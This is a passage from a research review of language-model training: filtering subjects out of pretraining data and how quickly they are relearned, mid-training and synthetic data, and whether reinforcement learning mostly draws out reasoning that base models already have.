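Token filtering again harmed medicine much more than document filtering did, but the harm to biology grew almost in proportion. With either filter, the harm to medicine was about three times the harm to biology. This is weaker support for token filtering than Rathi and Radford's result, although a document filter strict enough to do the same harm to medicine might have hurt biology more. A developer who wants a model to be good at biology would lose some of that ability with either filter.

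### How cheaply the subject comes back

The same models learned much of what they had missed with little additional training. Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned them on PubMed, a collection of medical papers, until they predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. At 1.03 billion parameters, this took 100,000 tokens (about 0.0005% of the pretraining tokens) after document filtering and 230,000 after token filtering.

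The filtered model probably caught up this quickly partly because recovery was measured by loss. Fine-tuning on medical papers teaches a model their style and vocabulary, and the unfiltered model was not fine-tuned this way. The filtered model could therefore match its loss while still knowing fewer facts. O'Brien's team tested specific facts, which a model has to learn more or less one by one, and this may help explain why their filtered models recovered much more slowly.

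Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, show that models can have some skill in a subject removed from pretraining. They trained models to predict moves in chess games in which no check occurs. The models' general chess judgement carried over to the first check in a new game, where they ranked the move actually played above all other legal replies in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for models with full training.

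The rule about check carried over less well. Another model's training games included checks, but it was never trained to predict the replies. It gave about half its probability to moves that would have been legal if the king were not in check, compared with 2% for a fully trained model.

Marosi and Antal express the contribution of other text as a number τ, the corpus support. If a model trains on only a fraction *f* of a skill's examples, its odds of getting an answer right, relative to a fully trained model with the same loss on everything else, are

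$$\frac{\text{odds}(f)}{\text{odds}(1)} = \frac{f+\tau}{1+\tau}$$

As the chess models improved, τ fell from about 0.15 to 0.015. A model with none of the examples would therefore have 13% of the fully trained model's odds early in training, but only 1.5% later. Models without the examples improve, but fully trained models pull further ahead, which fits the growing slowdown in Rathi and Radford's experiments. The formula predicted results for chess and for recall of capital cities without fitting, but other skills needed an extra fitted constant.

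When the researchers restored the missing examples late in training, the chess models learned the skill with less than 1% of the tokens that a new model needed. The figure is 3–7.5% if it includes some preparatory steps that used none of the restored examples. To test whether the models had just become faster learners in general, the researchers scrambled the labels of the correct moves, which made a rule that was equally hard for a new model. The partly trained models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens for the scrambled rule as for the real one, so they had already learned something specific to the missing skill.

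A similar test removed 97% of the documents about Rust, a programming language, from the training data of a model with 7 billion parameters. The filtered model predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model with the same loss on other text. Once the researchers restored the Rust documents, the filtered model made up half of the difference after training on only 2.1% as many tokens as it had taken the unfiltered model to become that accurate. Its ability to write usable code recovered more slowly. At first, 18% of its programs compiled, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. After more training, equal to 13% of the original run, the figures were 37% for the filtered model and 41% for the unfiltered one.

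A skill can therefore be partly latent in a model that never trained on an example of it. But in chess, models that had never trained on the skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to learn it as models that had learned it and then lost it.

The missing text also doesn't fully determine how much training a model needs to relearn the subject. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues from information theory that complete filtering makes a model independent of the removed documents but puts no limit on how fast it can later learn the subject. Glarou and Jaggi's main experiment supports this. In addition to filtering out medical documents, they occasionally trained their models to do worse on some of them. The largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, 20 times as many as after filtering alone, but still only 0.01%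 of pretraining.

### Leaks, prompts and behaviour

The effect of removing a subject depends heavily on how much of it the filter misses. Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of their classifier's labels and found that even a small increase in errors made the slowdown much smaller. A stricter threshold can compensate for a poor classifier, but it also removes more useful text. Filtering was also about ten times less effective when it started 40% of the way through training.

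They also suggest that a sufficiently large model might learn a subject from the few passages a filter misses, which would reverse the trend towards larger slowdowns. Nobody has published a test of this on a model near the frontier. O'Brien's runs used about 1/400 as much compute as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

A prompt can also supply what pretraining left out. O'Brien's team wrote 1,000 questions on the removed subject, each based on the abstract of a scientific paper. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. They could still read and use facts they had not learned, so removing a subject from pretraining restricts a model less if it can search for documents.

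Removing toxic text has had less consistent effects than removing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained without toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour after safety training. They suggest that scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small set of documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness needs no special knowledge and can emerge from ordinary text.

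Rathi and Radford's refusal experiment fits this explanation. They trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer all others. The model trained with placeholders refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. The document-filtered model did worse, refusing many ordinary questions too. Rathi and Radford think the placeholder model only had to tell unfamiliar words from familiar ones. That wouldn't work for toxicity, because an insult can consist entirely of words the model knows from harmless text. Neither team removed both knowledge and toxic text under the same conditions, so the distinction between them is still a hypothesis.

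## Mid-training and synthetic data

Marosi and Antal's chess models learned a missing skill quickly once its examples returned late in training. Developers use late data deliberately in mid-training, replacing much of the web text with text chosen for particular skills. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, found that saving a specialised mix for this stage significantly improved their models on many benchmarks. Language models write much of the text in such mixes, so whether mid-training works depends partly on this synthetic data.

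### How a mid-training run works

The learning rate sets how far the optimiser moves the parameters after each batch of text. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, Ettinger and colleagues began pretraining at a peak rate of 6 × 10⁻⁴ and lowered it smoothly to about a tenth of that. They stopped pretraining at 5.5 trillion tokens and switched to the mid-training data.

In mid-training, the learning rate usually falls linearly, often to zero. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a 16-billion-parameter model that reuses Olmo's mix and starts this stage at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴. While the rate is high, each batch partly undoes the effect of earlier ones. As it falls, the parameters settle, and the text from this period has a larger lasting effect. Citing evidence that models memorise most strongly near the end of training, Ettinger and colleagues removed passages from the mid-training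 data that matched benchmark questions.

*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that a model can gain more from fine-tuning if its learning rate is never lowered during pre-training.

High-quality web pages and scientific PDFs make up 32.5% of Olmo's 100-billion-token mid-training mix and keep the model from drifting too far from its pretraining text. Another 6.1% is instructions with responses, and the remaining 61% or so is mathematics, code, question answering and worked reasoning. Mid-training adds 1.8% to the 5.5 trillion tokens of pretraining. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the team ran this stage twice in parallel and merged the results, which raised its compute to 3.6% of that used for pretraining. The Instella team averaged the parameters of three variants, and the average outperformed each of them. Other developers use a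 larger share of late data. Alibaba's higher-quality stage for Qwen3 used about a seventh of all tokens.

To choose the data, Ettinger and colleagues ran small trials. A typical trial trained a model on 5 billion tokens of a candidate dataset and 5 billion tokens of web text while the learning rate fell. These are the gains in points from four mathematical datasets, relative to the model before the trial:

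| Dataset | How it was made | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolmino maths | Collection from the previous Olmo generation | +10.4 | +38.2 |
| TinyMATH | New problems modelled on MATH training problems | +13.2 | +13.9 |
| CraneMath | Mathematical web pages rewritten by Qwen3 | +18.5 | +27.4 |
| MegaMatt | Other mathematical web pages rewritten by Qwen3 | +8.0 | +13.0 |

These gains are large for so few tokens, but they overstate the effect of the datasets, because a falling learning rate improves a model even on ordinary text. For most other subjects, the team compared each trial with one on web text alone. In that comparison, multiple-choice questions made from Reddit discussions added 3 points on MMLU. Reasoning traces that demonstrate skills such as backtracking and debugging added about 14 points in mathematics and 14 to 20 on two coding tests, even compared with a trial whose data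 was already rich in mathematics and code.

### Preparing a model for reinforcement learning

Some effects of mid-training only become visible later. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave two base models of about 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps Qwen solved about 60% of the games and Llama about 30%.

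Gandhi and colleagues traced the gap to four habits: checking a result, abandoning a failing approach (backtracking), setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama. It even showed them more often than a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which still rarely backtracked. Reinforcement learning can do little to strengthen a useful habit that almost never appears in a model's successful attempts.

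To test this explanation, the researchers briefly fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that displayed the habits. Llama then caught up with Qwen under the same reinforcement learning. Solutions with wrong answers worked equally well as long as they showed the habits. Solutions padded to the same length with meaningless tokens left Llama at 30–35%. So Llama hadn't simply learned the answers or benefited from writing more.

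They then tried supplying the habits through continued pretraining on text unrelated to Countdown. A classifier picked out mathematical web pages that showed the habits and a control set that barely did. Qwen2.5-32B rewrote both sets as questions, thoughts and answers, producing 8.3 million tokens for each. Llama matched Qwen after training on the pages with the habits and improved little after training on the control pages. Because the same model rewrote both sets, its style can't explain the difference.

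Training a 3-billion-parameter model for one pass over 8.3 million tokens takes only about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. That is very little training for a new ability, which suggests that the habits were already latent in Llama and the extra text made them common enough for reinforcement learning to use. However, the evidence comes from one game and one small Llama model, and other tasks may depend on other habits.

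Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *OctoThinker*, worked on the same contrast with ordinary mathematics problems and far more text. When they applied reinforcement learning to Llama 3.2 3B, it tended to give a final answer immediately and then repeat itself until it reached the length limit. They mid-trained it on 200 billion tokens at a constant learning rate, mostly mathematical web pages that a larger Llama model had cleaned up. A further 20 billion tokens followed with a falling rate, in three versions. One had 30% long reasoning traces, another had shorter worked solutions, and a hybrid had both. These are scores before any reinforcement learning:

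| Test | Llama 3.2 3B | After 200 billion tokens | Long version | Hybrid version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 30.5 | 56.0 | 56.1 | 64.4 |
| MATH-500 | 7.4 | 22.4 | 25.8 | 30.8 |
| MMLU, science and maths subjects | 38.6 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 49.7 |

After reinforcement learning, the long version performed about as well as Qwen2.5 3B, and the hybrid version did slightly worse despite its better base-model scores in the table. Base-model scores also failed to predict performance after reinforcement learning in other experiments. For example, a model mid-trained on 100 billion tokens scored about the same as one stopped at 70 billion, but did better after reinforcement learning. A developer who chooses mid-training data by base-model benchmarks alone could therefore pick the wrong data.

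The type of text mattered as well as the amount. In runs of 20 billion tokens, training on one collection of mathematical pages led to large gains from reinforcement learning, while training on another, FineMath, led to very small gains. Long reasoning traces helped but made reinforcement learning unstable, as answers suddenly grew longer and scores dropped. Changing the prompt and gradually raising the length limit fixed most of this instability.

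Wang's team changed the data and added compute at the same time, so we can't tell from their final models how much the same amount of extra training on general web text would have helped. They also didn't test whether using the compute for reinforcement learning would have helped more, but later controlled experiments do.

### Reasoning data early or late

If reasoning text prepares a model for later training, developers might do better to include it from the start. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, trained four 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on 1 trillion tokens each. One had no added reasoning data. In the others, reasoning data made up 20% of the text, drawn from a large varied collection, a small set of carefully made long solutions, or both. All four then went through fine-tuning on the small set. These are average scores, on a harder group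 of tests after fine-tuning:

| Reasoning data in pretraining | After pretraining | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 |
| None, with twice the fine-tuning data | 52.7 | 34.0 |
| Small, high-quality set | 55.0 | 37.3 |
| Large, varied collection | 64.1 | 46.7 |
| Both | 64.1 | 51.0 |

Adding the small set to the large collection made no difference at first but improved scores by more than 4 points after fine-tuning. The advantage of early reasoning data also persisted after reinforcement learning, when the model that had both collections averaged 56.7 and the model with neither averaged 37.9.

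Akter and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can't make up for a lack of reasoning data in pretraining. Their results don't fully support this, because they tested only one doubling of the fine-tuning data. It raised the score of the model pretrained without reasoning data by 4 points, and another gain of that size would put that model ahead of the weakest of the three pretrained with reasoning data. The total amount of reasoning data also differed. Those three models trained on 200 billion tokens of it before fine-tuning, while the doubling added at most about 155 billion, assuming every new example filled the 32,000-token limit. The experiment therefore shows that a lot of early reasoning data helps, but not that the same tokens would help less during fine-tuning.

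The comparison between the two collections has a similar problem. The small set had 1.2 million examples, so it must have been repeated at least several times to fill 200 billion tokens. Some of the advantage that Akter and colleagues attribute to variety may instead come from less repetition.

### How developers make synthetic text

Developers mostly use three methods to make training text with a language model, and Olmo's mid-training data includes text made with all three. In rephrasing, the model rewrites an existing document, as with the mathematical web pages in CraneMath. In question generation, it writes new problems or turns a document into questions and answers. For TinyMATH, the team generated 100 variations on each of 7,500 problems, then wrote solutions as Python programs and as conversations about them. In distillation, developers collect text from a stronger model. Ettinger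 and colleagues collected reasoning traces from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, and for one set they used a program to discard traces with wrong answers.

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, compared ways of rephrasing. In most of their experiments, they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens, half of them web pages with high educational scores and half rewrites of such pages by Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model. Only the instructions for rewriting changed. The scores are averages over twelve benchmarks:

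| Training text | Score |
|---|---|
| Educational web pages only | 11.8 |
| DCLM-Baseline only | 13.8 |
| Half rewritten as extracted knowledge | 11.8 |
| Half rewritten in the style of Wikipedia | 13.1 |
| Half rewritten as tutorials | 14.3 |
| Half rewritten as varied questions and answers | 14.6 |
| Half rewritten as tables, each with a question | 14.8 |
| Half rewritten as maths problems with solutions | 15.3 |

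Repeated runs with different random seeds varied by less than half a point, so the larger differences are real. The results also agree with the Olmo team's trials of Nemotron-CC. The team kept the diverse questions and answers and dropped four other kinds of rewrite that did worse than natural text.

Using a larger generator improved results only up to a certain size. With the maths instructions, scores rose from 13.8 to 15.3 when the generator grew from 270 million to 1 billion parameters, but were only 14.8 with a 27-billion-parameter generator. The choice of model mattered more than its size. Scores averaged 16.6 over four formats with the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2, compared with 14.5 to 15.5 for five other small models. SmolLM2 may have done better because its fine-tuning included rewriting tasks.

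The quality of the source pages mattered less than one might expect. A mix of the best pages and rewrites of the pages with the lowest educational scores scored 13.0, higher than the best pages alone. A developer can therefore get useful training data by rewriting text that a filter would discard.

Niklaus and colleagues also trained larger models on the same number of tokens, so the effect of changing the data can be compared with the effect of adding compute. On text from the 270-million-parameter generator, a model about five times larger scored 0.6 points higher than the original model but used five times the training compute. Switching to text from the 1-billion-parameter generator raised the original model's score by 1.5 points.

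Some of the improvement comes from matching the style of the tests. In a later comparison with SmolLM2 as the generator, the table format raised scores on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, by 18.7 points over DCLM-Baseline. That gain alone raises the twelve-test average by about 1.6 points. On the common-sense tests HellaSwag and PIQA, every synthetic format did worse than DCLM-Baseline.

### Extra tokens or borrowed skills

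One view is that synthetic text turns compute into usable tokens when human text is scarce. Another is that the generator passes on skills it already has, as DistilBERT's teacher did.

For rephrased web pages, the evidence suggests that the benefit comes mainly from extra tokens, not from skills transferred from the generator. If skill transfer were the main benefit, the 27-billion-parameter generator should have produced much better data than the 1-billion-parameter one, but it did not. SmolLM2's text was also better for training than that of a Qwen3 model of the same size, even though only 68% of a sample of SmolLM2's maths rewrites contained a complete solution, while all of Qwen3's did. Kim and colleagues' self-distillation result supports the same explanation, since the generator was no larger than the model that learned from it.

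Transfer from the generator still can't be ruled out. Even the smallest useful generators were finished models that had trained on far more than 21 billion tokens, and a small model in a short training run may be unable to benefit from a large generator's abilities. A 4-billion-parameter generator did help when the instructions were more complex.

Reasoning traces look much more like skills borrowed from a stronger model. Olmo's came partly from OpenAI's models, and OctoThinker's partly from DeepSeek's. These traces contain long sequences of attempts, checks and corrections that are rare in web text, and a weaker model would struggle to produce good ones. But the stronger model isn't always the original source of the skill. In Gandhi's continued-pretraining experiment, some human-written pages already showed these habits, and the researchers made them more frequent by selecting those pages.

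Generation itself can be cheap. Niklaus and colleagues used SmolLM2 to produce a dataset of 486 billion tokens, called FinePhrase. At 2*N* operations per token, writing it took about 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 8% of what a 7-billion-parameter model would need to train on it once. An earlier dataset, REWIRE, used a 70-billion-parameter generator to write 400 billion tokens. By the same estimate, writing that text took more than three times the compute a 7-billion-parameter model would need to train on it. (Neither figure includes reading the source pages or training the generator.)

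### Collapse and loss of variety

Model collapse is the gradual loss of quality and variety when models train on the output of earlier models. Rare content disappears first. Suppose a phrase occurs in one document in a million, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a million documents. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the phrase, in which case a new model trained only on them could not learn it. Each further generation can lose more, and only human text can restore what was lost.

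Niklaus and colleagues cite Shumailov and colleagues' 2024 work on model collapse as a reason to keep web text in the mix. In their own experiments, a model trained on tutorials alone scored 12.3, compared with 14.3 for one trained on tutorials and web pages. The loss was mostly in everyday language and common sense. For maths problems, removing the web pages made almost no difference (15.2 against 15.3). Every mixture they tested, from 10% to 90% synthetic text, beat the web baseline of 13.8, and mixtures with 60–80% synthetic text scored best, at around 16.8.

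They did find a loss of variety within single datasets, which they call template collapse. Of 10,000 maths rewrites by Qwen3, 7,619 began with the same word, "Problem", while SmolLM2 used 1,897 different openings. Across generators, more rigid formatting correlated weakly with worse results (−0.29). This could explain why the model that was better at following instructions produced less useful text.

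These results show that a large share of synthetic text does not always ruin a model. But rephrasing is a mild case, because each output starts from a different human document, which preserves much of the variety in subject matter. The experiments also cover only one generation of training on synthetic text. Longer chains already exist. Qwen3 was trained partly on synthetic text and then used to rewrite pages for Olmo 3, and those pages improved results in Olmo 3's trials. That is encouraging, but standard benchmarks are a poor test for collapse, because they mostly measure common skills and collapse would begin with rare ones.

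## What fine-tuning and reinforcement learning bring out of a base model

In Gandhi's and Wang's experiments, a small Llama model improved far more with reinforcement learning if earlier training had given it useful reasoning habits. That fits the claim that post-training mostly elicits skills the base model already has. Researchers first made this claim about conversation, where the evidence is fairly strong, and later extended it to mathematical reasoning, where they still disagree.

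### Learning to answer like an assistant

The superficial alignment hypothesis comes from *LIMA* (2023), which describes a 65-billion-parameter Llama model, also called LIMA, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples. Judges tended to prefer its answers to those of Alpaca 65B, which was fine-tuned on 52 times as much data. LIMA did at least as well as Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, on 58% of prompts. GPT-4 usually gave better answers, but when used as the judge, it rated LIMA's answer above its own 19% of the time.

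*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) describes a method that requires no training. It puts a few sample exchanges (about 1,000 tokens in the standard version) before the user's question, so the base model continues in the same style. With this prompt, the base version of Mistral 7B got an average rating of 4.63, compared with 4.44 for Mistral's own fine-tuned version.

A strong base model evidently knows enough to answer everyday requests and mostly needs to learn the format. Neither study provides much evidence about hard problems, because people can prefer an answer for its tone or layout. Better evidence about reasoning comes from attempts to match RLVR models' scores while changing the base model as little as possible.

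### Reasoning scores from sampling alone

A language model normally picks each token with the probability it assigned to that token. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) changed only this step, sampling whole answers in proportion to $p^{4}$, where *p* is the base model's probability for the complete answer. An answer twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

Low-temperature sampling, a common shortcut, applies the power to one token at a time, which can give a very different result. Suppose a model starts a problem with step A 40% of the time and step B 60%. Step A leads to a single solution, while step B leads to three, each with an overall probability of 20%. Low-temperature sampling weights A by 0.4⁴ and B by 0.6⁴, so it chooses A only 16% of the time. Power sampling weights A by 0.4⁴ and B by 3 × 0.2⁴, so it chooses A 84% of the time, because A leads to the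 most likely complete solution.

Nobody can list every possible answer to calculate these probabilities exactly, so Karan and Du approximate them. Their program drafts part of an answer, picks a random position, and has the model rewrite everything after it. The program then keeps either the old or the new version, with odds that depend on the probability the model assigns to each. This takes about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The table compares scores on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The reinforcement learning used problems from the MATH training set.

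| Model | Test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
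| Phi-3.5-mini | HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

On MATH500, power sampling gave the two Qwen models about 86% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Lowering the temperature alone gave 67% of that gain for the first model and 54% for the second. Much of the gain therefore comes from avoiding unlikely tokens.

The other rows are weaker evidence. Phi had already been instruction-tuned, and reinforcement learning made it worse at programming and barely better at mathematics, which suggests a poor training run. The two Qwen models have identical base scores on both HumanEval and the science test GPQA, which looks more like a copying error than a coincidence.

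### Steering vectors and very small updates

Researchers can also intervene inside the base model as it writes. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) compared base models with "thinking" models trained from them to reason at length. They grouped the sentences in each thinking model's reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds, based on the model's internal activity. For each kind, they trained a steering vector, a list of numbers that is added to the base model's activity to push it towards that kind of reasoning.

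The base model then wrote the answers while the thinking model ran alongside it. Where the two predicted different next tokens, the thinking model's activity determined which vector to add. These are scores on MATH500:

| Base model | How the thinking model was trained | Base | Base with steering | Thinking model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% |
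| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Distillation | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% |

Across three mathematics tests, steering recovered an average of 76% of the gap for models trained with reinforcement learning, but only 11% for distilled models, which learned to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. In the reinforcement-learning models, steering affected only about 5–12% of tokens. Random vectors of the same size lowered scores, so the direction of the steering vectors mattered.

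Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already perform, while distillation teaches new ones. Their comparison at 32 billion parameters supports this, since the same base model gained 21 points with the vectors for the reinforcement-learning model and 5 with those for the distilled model. But saying that base models "know how to reason" is a bit strong, because the steered model depends on the thinking model to choose its next step, and the researchers trained the vectors to reproduce the thinking model's tokens. On the two harder tests, steering recovered only about half of the gap for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models trained with reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues also acknowledge that the low figure for distillation may partly reflect a failure to find good vectors.

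Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, measured how small a change to the weights could be. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each weight matrix *W* of the network by adding

$$\Delta W = U\Sigma\,(v_1 P_1 + v_2 P_2 + \dots + v_u P_u)\,V^{\top}$$

*U*, Σ and *V* describe the strongest patterns already present in *W*, and the $P_i$ are fixed random matrices. Training changes only the numbers $v_i$, which many matrices can share. Training 13 of these numbers (26 bytes) with reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. Supervised fine-tuning reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120.

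Thirteen parameters, or 26 bytes, can't hold a method for solving word problems, so the model must already have had most of what it needed. Morris and colleagues suggest that training may change only the style of the answers, for example by making them longer. The size of the gain is uncertain, however, because a second table in the same paper uses a baseline from earlier work, in which the model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before this training. Against that baseline, the 13 parameters add only 3.6 points.

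The starting model had also been through instruction tuning, so some of the latent skill may have come from that. The same paper includes results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had not. These are averages over six mathematics tests:

| Numbers trained | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 13 | 50.1% | not given |
| 196 | 53.2% | 43.7% |
| 392 | 54.4% | 52.8% |
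| All 7.6 billion | 55.2% | 59.5% |

Training just 196 parameters gave the instruction-tuned model 87% of the gain from full training, but gave the base model only 29%. With 392 trained parameters, still a tiny update, the base model got 70%. Llama models generally needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, so how easily training brings out a skill depends on the model's earlier training or design.

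### Measuring what a model can solve at all

Pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct, helps to tell a latent skill from an absent one. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

At a 2% success rate, the chance that all 128 attempts fail is 0.98¹²⁸, or about 8%, so pass@128 is about 92%. A model that scores very poorly with one attempt per problem can therefore solve most problems if it gets enough attempts and something checks the answers.

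Researchers don't know *p* and have to estimate it from samples. Simply putting the observed success rate into the formula gives values that are too low on average. The usual estimator draws *n* answers, counts the *c* correct ones, and calculates the share of all possible sets of *k* answers that contain at least one of them:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

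If one of four answers is correct, it appears in three of the six possible pairs, so the estimate of pass@2 is 50%. The simple formula gives 1 − 0.75², or 44%.

The ranking of two models can reverse as *k*, the number of attempts per problem, grows. Suppose one model has a 2% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while another always solves half of the problems and never the rest. The second model scores higher at *k* = 1 (50% to 2%) but lower at *k* = 128 (50% to about 92%).

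### Where base models overtake trained ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. For mathematics, they compared four base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B) to versions trained by reinforcement learning. They sampled up to 128 answers per problem on most tests and up to 1,024 on the harder ones. They also tested programming models and a model that solves mathematics problems that include pictures.

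The trained models did better when *k*, the number of attempts per problem, was small. The base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and usually went ahead. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at *k* = 128. On AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model never did, but it never solved four that the starting model did.

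Yue and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics. They tested it on other problems from the same collection and on MATH500:

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
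| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The first 150 training steps produced most of the improvement in single-attempt accuracy and barely lowered accuracy at *k* = 256. Of the six reinforcement learning algorithms compared, three slightly beat the base model at *k* = 256 on Omni-MATH, and all six did on MATH500. The claim that base models consistently do better at *k* = 256 is therefore too strong. The evidence is clearer that none of the algorithms enlarged the set of solvable problems much and that longer training shrank it.

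Large values of *k* can reward lucky guesses, which probably explain some of the crossovers on AIME but can't explain the whole pattern. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce at least one correct answer in 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems. On GSM8K, the base model had a valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME, after they removed problems that the model could guess, it had a valid solution in five of the six clear cases. The programming results are also evidence against guessing, because a guessed program is very unlikely to pass every test.

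The training runs were also short and used only 2,000 problems. At 128 problems per step, 450 steps is about 29 passes over them. By then the model solved 42.5% of its training problems on the first attempt but only 28.3% of the test problems, which suggests it had partly memorised the training set. Longer training on more varied problems might not narrow the model in the same way. Increasing the number of attempts per problem during training from 8 to 32 raised pass@128 slightly, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether much larger runs could beat the base model.

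The choice of tasks is a more serious limitation. Qwen2.5-7B already solves 96% of MATH500 within 256 attempts, so training can make very few additional problems solvable. Detecting new skills requires problems that the base model almost never solves, and some experiments with such problems report gains beyond the base model.

Yue's team also tested whether the trained models did worse at large *k* only because their answers had become too similar. Raising the sampling temperature until their answers were as varied as the base model's helped a little but didn't close the gap. By contrast, a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by training on its solutions beat its base model at every *k*, which agrees with Venhoff's finding that steering vectors recover little of what distillation adds.

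The apparent gain from reinforcement learning also depends partly on how researchers test the base model. On MATH500, Yue and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-7B at 34.5%, Karan and Du at 49.8%, and Venhoff and colleagues, who always took the most likely token, at 63.9%. The first two papers report nearly the same score after reinforcement learning, about 74%, so the measured gain is about 40 points in the first and 24 in the second.

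### Reinforcement learning settles on one pretrained format

These studies used models whose pretraining text is mostly secret, so they can't trace a skill to its source. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on public mathematical text. The mixtures also contained up to three sets of worked solutions, each with a recognisable format:

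- TinyGSM, 12.3 million problems with short programs as solutions
- OpenMathInstruct1, 1.8 million problems with programs in a different style
- OpenMathInstruct2, 14 million problems with solutions in ordinary language

After pretraining, the models answered GSM8K questions in a mixture of these formats. Reinforcement learning on GSM8K then shifted nearly all the answers to one format, usually within the first pass over the questions. Accuracy rose fastest during this shift. For a small model pretrained on all three sets, that format was TinyGSM's. The model's pass@64 fell slightly by the end of training, much as in Yue's experiments.

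Reinforcement learning usually amplified the format in which the model was already most accurate, even if another format was more common. In one small model, 62% of answers were in the OpenMathInstruct1 format before reinforcement learning and 28% were in TinyGSM's, but TinyGSM's became dominant. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the OpenMathInstruct1 text in pretraining, the initial proportions were similar, but the OpenMathInstruct1 format became dominant and the final accuracy was lower. So reinforcement learning can amplify a format that leads to lower accuracy, and the pretraining mixture affects which format it amplifies in ways that aren't apparent from the model's initial answers.

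The format a model settled on also depended on its size. The 1-billion-parameter model, pretrained on the same mixture as the small one, settled on ordinary language, although that had been its rarest format and not its most accurate. Zhao and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at reaching correct answers in ordinary language, while smaller ones rely on simple programs.

The improvement wasn't all formatting. Reinforcement learning used only GSM8K questions, but scores on MATH-500 (the same test as MATH500) also rose. These are single-attempt scores for the 1-billion-parameter models:

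| Worked solutions in pretraining | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 4.8% | 9.6% |
| TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | 8.6% | 12.6% |
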